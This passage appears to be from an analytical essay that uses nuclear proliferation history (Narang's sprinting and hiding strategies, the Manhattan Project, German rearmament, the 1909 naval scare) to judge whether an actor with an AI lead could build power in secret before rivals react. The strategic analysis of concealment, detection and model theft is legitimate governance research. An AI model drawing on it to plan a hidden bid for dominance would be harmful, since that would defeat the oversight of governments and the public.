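- *Hiding*: the state puts secrecy before speed, hoping to have a finished weapon before anyone can stop it.

A hedger is in much the same position as a country that has an AI lead but hasn't begun conversion. A state that sprints can still build in secret. The United States and the Soviet Union both hid their bomb programmes, but they didn't accept long delays to keep them hidden.

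The table shows what happened to three sprinters and five hiders. The dates are Narang's and are approximate.

| State | Strategy | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Sprinting | 1945–1949 | Tested a bomb |
| France | Sprinting | 1954–1960 | Tested a bomb |
| China | Sprinting | 1958–1964 | Tested a bomb |
| Iraq | Hiding | 1981–1991 | The Gulf War and UN inspectors ended the programme |
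| Taiwan | Hiding | 1974–1988 | The United States forced it to stop after a senior nuclear scientist defected |
| Libya | Hiding | 1981–2003 | Gave up equipment it had never learned to use |
| Syria | Hiding | 2000–2007 | Israel bombed the reactor |
| South Africa | Hiding | 1974–1979 | Built a bomb |

The other sprinters were the United States, Britain and India, and all six sprinters succeeded. So did the three states that finished their programmes under another state's protection: Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Of the ten states that hid their programmes, only South Africa got a bomb that way. The remaining hiders were Iran, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Algeria and Pakistan. Pakistan succeeded only after the United States began to shield it.

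Even South Africa's programme was noticed, although its rivals couldn't establish how far it had got. In 1977, Soviet and American satellites photographed a nuclear test site that South Africa had prepared in the Kalahari Desert. According to declassified assessments published by the Wilson Center, the CIA thought South Africa had probably been preparing a series of tests, but found no clear ability to make highly enriched uranium. In the MIT News article *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, Narang says that the United States had poor coverage of the Southern Hemisphere and that South Africa was very good at obscuring what its enrichment plants could do. Most of the world learned of the weapons only in 1993, after South Africa had dismantled them.

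### Did hiding slow the programmes down?

Narang argues that hiding a weapons programme slowed it down. A state that hid its programme scattered the work among small sites, kept its teams apart and chose technology that was easy to conceal even if it was inefficient. The delay gave other states more time to find the programme.

Narang's dates fit this argument only loosely. The six sprints took four to nine years, averaging just over six. The nine hidden programmes that produced no bomb lasted 11 years on average before they ended or, in Pakistan's case, gained a protector. But South Africa's hidden programme did produce a bomb, and it took only five years, the same as the United States and less than Britain, France, China or India. South Africa had a head start because it had been hedging since 1969. He also counts a state as finished once others credibly believe it can test a device, which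 may be well before it has a usable weapon.

The dates also give a rough idea of how likely a long programme is to end without a bomb. The ten hiders spent a total of about 104 years in hiding, and eight of their programmes ended without a bomb, or one every 13 years. If that risk were constant, a programme would have a 68% chance of lasting five years and a 32% chance of lasting fifteen. The real risk probably isn't constant, since Narang expects a programme to become much easier to spot as it nears completion. Several of these programmes also ended for reasons other than discovery.

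### Why the count is misleading

The success rates of these strategies are hard to compare because, in Narang's theory, states in different circumstances choose different strategies. A state considers building a bomb when it faces a serious threat without a superpower's formal promise of protection, and its leaders, officers and scientists agree that it needs a bomb. If it judges that other states couldn't stop it by force or sanctions, it sprints. If it judges that they could, it looks for a major power to shelter it, and hides if it can't find one.

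The states that hide their programmes are therefore those with the most to fear from discovery and nobody to protect them. China rushed to build its bomb knowing that the Americans were watching. In the early 1960s the United States tried to push the Soviet Union into ending the Chinese programme, but neither country attacked. Iraq and Syria, which hid their programmes, could not count on being spared an attack.

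A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose a strong state has a 95% chance of getting the bomb whatever it does, while a weak one has a 5% chance if it builds openly and a 10% chance if it hides. If all the strong states sprint and all the weak ones hide, sprinters succeed 95% of the time and hiders 10%. Hiding then looks far worse than sprinting, even though it doubled the weak states' chances.

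The groups also started at different times. Five of the six sprinters began before 1968, when states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while all ten hiders began in 1970 or later. The hiders faced satellites, inspectors and export controls that hardly existed when the first sprinters started.

Some states that hid their programmes also lacked engineers. In 1995, Libya ordered 20 assembled centrifuges, and parts for 200 more, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. It later obtained a warhead design and 1.7 tons of uranium compound to feed the centrifuges. Libya hid these purchases rather well, and the United States and Britain did not know how much it had bought. But its scientists couldn't run the machines, and its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, offered to surrender the programme in 1999, four years before he did so.

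Narang's theory correctly predicts 40 of the 46 strategies that the 29 states adopted over time. This accuracy makes the problem worse, because the more closely a state's situation determines its strategy, the fewer similar states chose differently. Switzer (2024), in a review also titled *Seeking The Bomb*, calls the theory a heuristic rather than a testable statistical model. He argues that a state's belief in its protector matters more than a signed treaty. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, points out that Narang leaves out states that never seriously considered a bomb. Some of them may have ruled one out because they expected to be caught, and their absence hides part of the effect of detection.

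A fairer comparison would match states by exposure to attack, skill and period, then measure whether those that put secrecy first took longer to reach each stage, such as producing the first kilogram of bomb material. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) records the threats each state faced, its power relative to its adversaries and the protection of its allies, which would help with the matching. But with only ten hiders, there would be few good matches.

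Pakistan offers a different comparison because its situation changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to its nuclear work. It hid its programme from 1972 until the end of 1979, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States then needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance, so American officials shielded the programme from sanctions, in some cases by lying to Congress. Pakistan sped up and took greater risks to buy parts abroad. Narang thinks it might have succeeded without this protection, but probably later. The case supports the claim that hiding slows a programme, but we can't tell from it how much, since the faster work of the 1980s built on what Pakistan had done in the 1970s.

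### The Manhattan Project

The American bomb programme was both secret and fast. The army took it over in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. By then the programme had spent about $2 billion and, at its peak, employed more than 100,000 people. Germany never learned how far the Americans had got. When German nuclear scientists in British captivity heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it.

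The Manhattan Project had advantages that an AI leader can't expect. German aircraft couldn't reach Tennessee or New Mexico, and no satellites existed. Newspapers accepted wartime censorship. The project cost under 1% of American war spending, so its huge orders for steel and copper were a small part of the wider military build-up. The government could also afford to build several kinds of plant at once instead of waiting to learn which worked best, and this made up for much of the time lost to secrecy.

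The secrecy that worked against Germany failed against the Soviet Union. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed the Soviets about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured the Soviets that the design was not an American trick. The design was especially useful because the Western allies had bought up the best uranium ore, and the poorer ore left to the Soviets was better suited to making plutonium than a uranium bomb.

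Rushing made the project easier to spy on. The project needed physicists too badly to be choosy, several agencies shared the work of catching spies, and its leaders cared more about avoiding scrutiny from Congress than about security. Rushed hiring makes each worker more likely to leak, so a slower programme can be safer.

Soviet agents had reported on British and American bomb research since 1941, but the Soviet Union was slow to act and kept its own project small until Hiroshima. Stalin then ordered an all-out effort, and the first Soviet test followed in August 1949, four years after the Americans had shown that the bomb worked. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped the Soviets up, but that they could have built a bomb within a few years without it.

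Days after Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of its atomic bomb project that revealed some of what it had kept secret. Officials thought the Soviets would soon learn most of the contents anyway, and wanted to make clear what former staff could and couldn't discuss. The Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers. Knowing roughly which methods worked saved them time even where the report left out the details.

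American and British investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decoded Soviet messages. In the doubling model, a leader can start racing the same day it gets caught, but a real leader may not find out for years that its rivals know.

### German rearmament

Germany's rearmament between the world wars is the closest of these cases to hiding first and racing later. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and an air force. During the 1920s the army trained small numbers of pilots and tank crews at secret bases in the Soviet Union. After Hitler took power in 1933, the programme quickly became too large to hide. By early 1935 foreign governments knew that the army had more than twice the legal number of men.

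In February 1933 Hitler told his generals that Germany's military build-up would be the most dangerous time, because it would show whether France had any statesmen. He said that if France had any, it would attack before Germany was ready.

In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and, a week later, that it was bringing back conscription for an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy condemned the announcement in April but imposed no sanctions and sent no troops. In June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet up to 35% the size of Britain's.

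The switch to open rearmament mainly gave Germany more soldiers. A government can hide a flying school but not the call-up of hundreds of thousands of young men. Open conscription enlarged Germany's reserve of trained men every year, and when the country mobilised in 1939 it could field about 100 divisions. Secrecy had held back spending much less than it held back the parts of rearmament that needed the public to take part. Estimates differ, but military spending seems to have at least doubled between 1933 and 1934, while the programme was still officially secret, and then grown about two and a half times over the next two years.

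Hitler also used the announcement to exaggerate, falsely telling visiting British ministers that his air force had already caught up with Britain's. The claim alarmed Britain, but it also led its government to expand its own air force sooner.

Germany was still vulnerable when it stopped hiding its rearmament in 1935. The French army could probably still have defeated the German one. Germany got away with rearming openly because its rivals disagreed about what to do and dreaded another war. An AI leader that copied this plan would be relying on the same hesitation, and it would find out whether its rivals were willing to fight only after it had announced its programme.

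### The naval alarm of 1909

A state can also provoke its rivals into responding to a secret build-up that isn't happening. In the early 1900s Britain and Germany were competing to build dreadnoughts, battleships whose speed and heavy guns had made older ones obsolete. Germany had published its plans in a naval law, which provided for four large warships a year from 1908.

Late in 1908 British officials learned that German shipyards had received orders for some ships before the German parliament had voted the money. They also heard that Krupp, the German arms maker, had greatly expanded its gun works. Guns and their turrets took a long time to make, so the extra capacity suggested that Germany could finish ships faster than the law required. In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, Britain's navy minister, told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912.

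McKenna had asked for six new ships, while other ministers wanted only four. The cabinet compromised on four at once and four more if needed. Opposition politicians and newspapers campaigned under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and in July the government agreed to build all eight. Australia and New Zealand each paid for another.

Germany turned out to have nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. It had placed some orders early, apparently to keep the yards busy and get better prices, but it hadn't completed the ships ahead of schedule. Germany therefore faced the response that a secret acceleration would have provoked, without gaining any extra ships.

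Britain decided how to respond within about nine months of the first reports, far sooner than the United States decided to bomb Fordow. Building more ships was easier to agree on than starting a war, because the ships would have been useful even if the suspicion was wrong. Rivals of an AI leader could similarly respond to an ambiguous sign by buying more chips or building more factories.

More openness might have saved Britain and Germany money. Britain suggested that each side's naval attachés visit the other's yards to check progress on the ships, but the two governments did not agree on it. Germany's naval law was public, so British officials worried about factories whose purpose they could only guess, rather than about Germany's declared plans. A rival might worry in the same way if it saw an AI leader expand its production of motors or machine tools.

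### How far the comparison with AI goes

A state benefits from a nuclear programme only once it has a weapon. A state with nine-tenths of the plutonium for its first bomb has no bomb, and an attack that destroys the plant at that point may leave it with nothing to show for ten years of work. Once it has a weapon, others can hardly stop it. Narang notes that no state has ever tried to destroy another's small nuclear arsenal, since some of the weapons might survive. Weak states are therefore tempted to hide their programmes until the last moment, even though this usually fails.

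Industrial capacity has no such threshold. A leader caught halfway keeps what it has built unless rivals destroy it, but no single factory makes the leader safe. The nuclear record therefore probably exaggerates both how much a hidden industrial programme would lose if discovered and how much it would gain by finishing. The record is a better guide to AI-designed weapons that work only in large numbers, such as a missile shield.

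States are still in danger after they acquire their first bomb. Narang compared how often nuclear states other than the two superpowers got into military disputes in the 20 years before and after they acquired the bomb. Disputes were more common in the ten years or so on either side of acquisition. He included only states that succeeded, so the result leaves out programmes ended by attacks.

AI is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies took thousands of pages and tiny samples, including 162 micrograms of enriched uranium, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and plants. A thief who copies a trained AI model already has the finished product. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen research ideas would matter less if progress comes mainly from making models larger, because a rival would still need the computing power. That is true of ideas, but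 the need for computing power makes a stolen model more valuable, because the victim has already paid for the training. Factories are closer to the nuclear case, because a rival that steals the design of a robot plant still has to build the plant.

Governments ran all the weapons programmes in this section, while companies hold much of the current AI lead. A company has to hire, sell and raise money in public, and it can't censor the press. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that money will tempt AI spies more than it tempted the mostly ideological spies of the 1940s, partly because the penalties for spying on a private firm are lower. The United States and China are both powerful enough to sprint in Narang's sense, so the failures of Iraq, Libya and Syria are weak evidence of how either would fare. A company that tried to dominate on its own would be more like those three states,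 because its own government could shut it down. If its government protected it instead, it would be more like Pakistan in the 1980s, able to move fast for as long as its protector still needed it.
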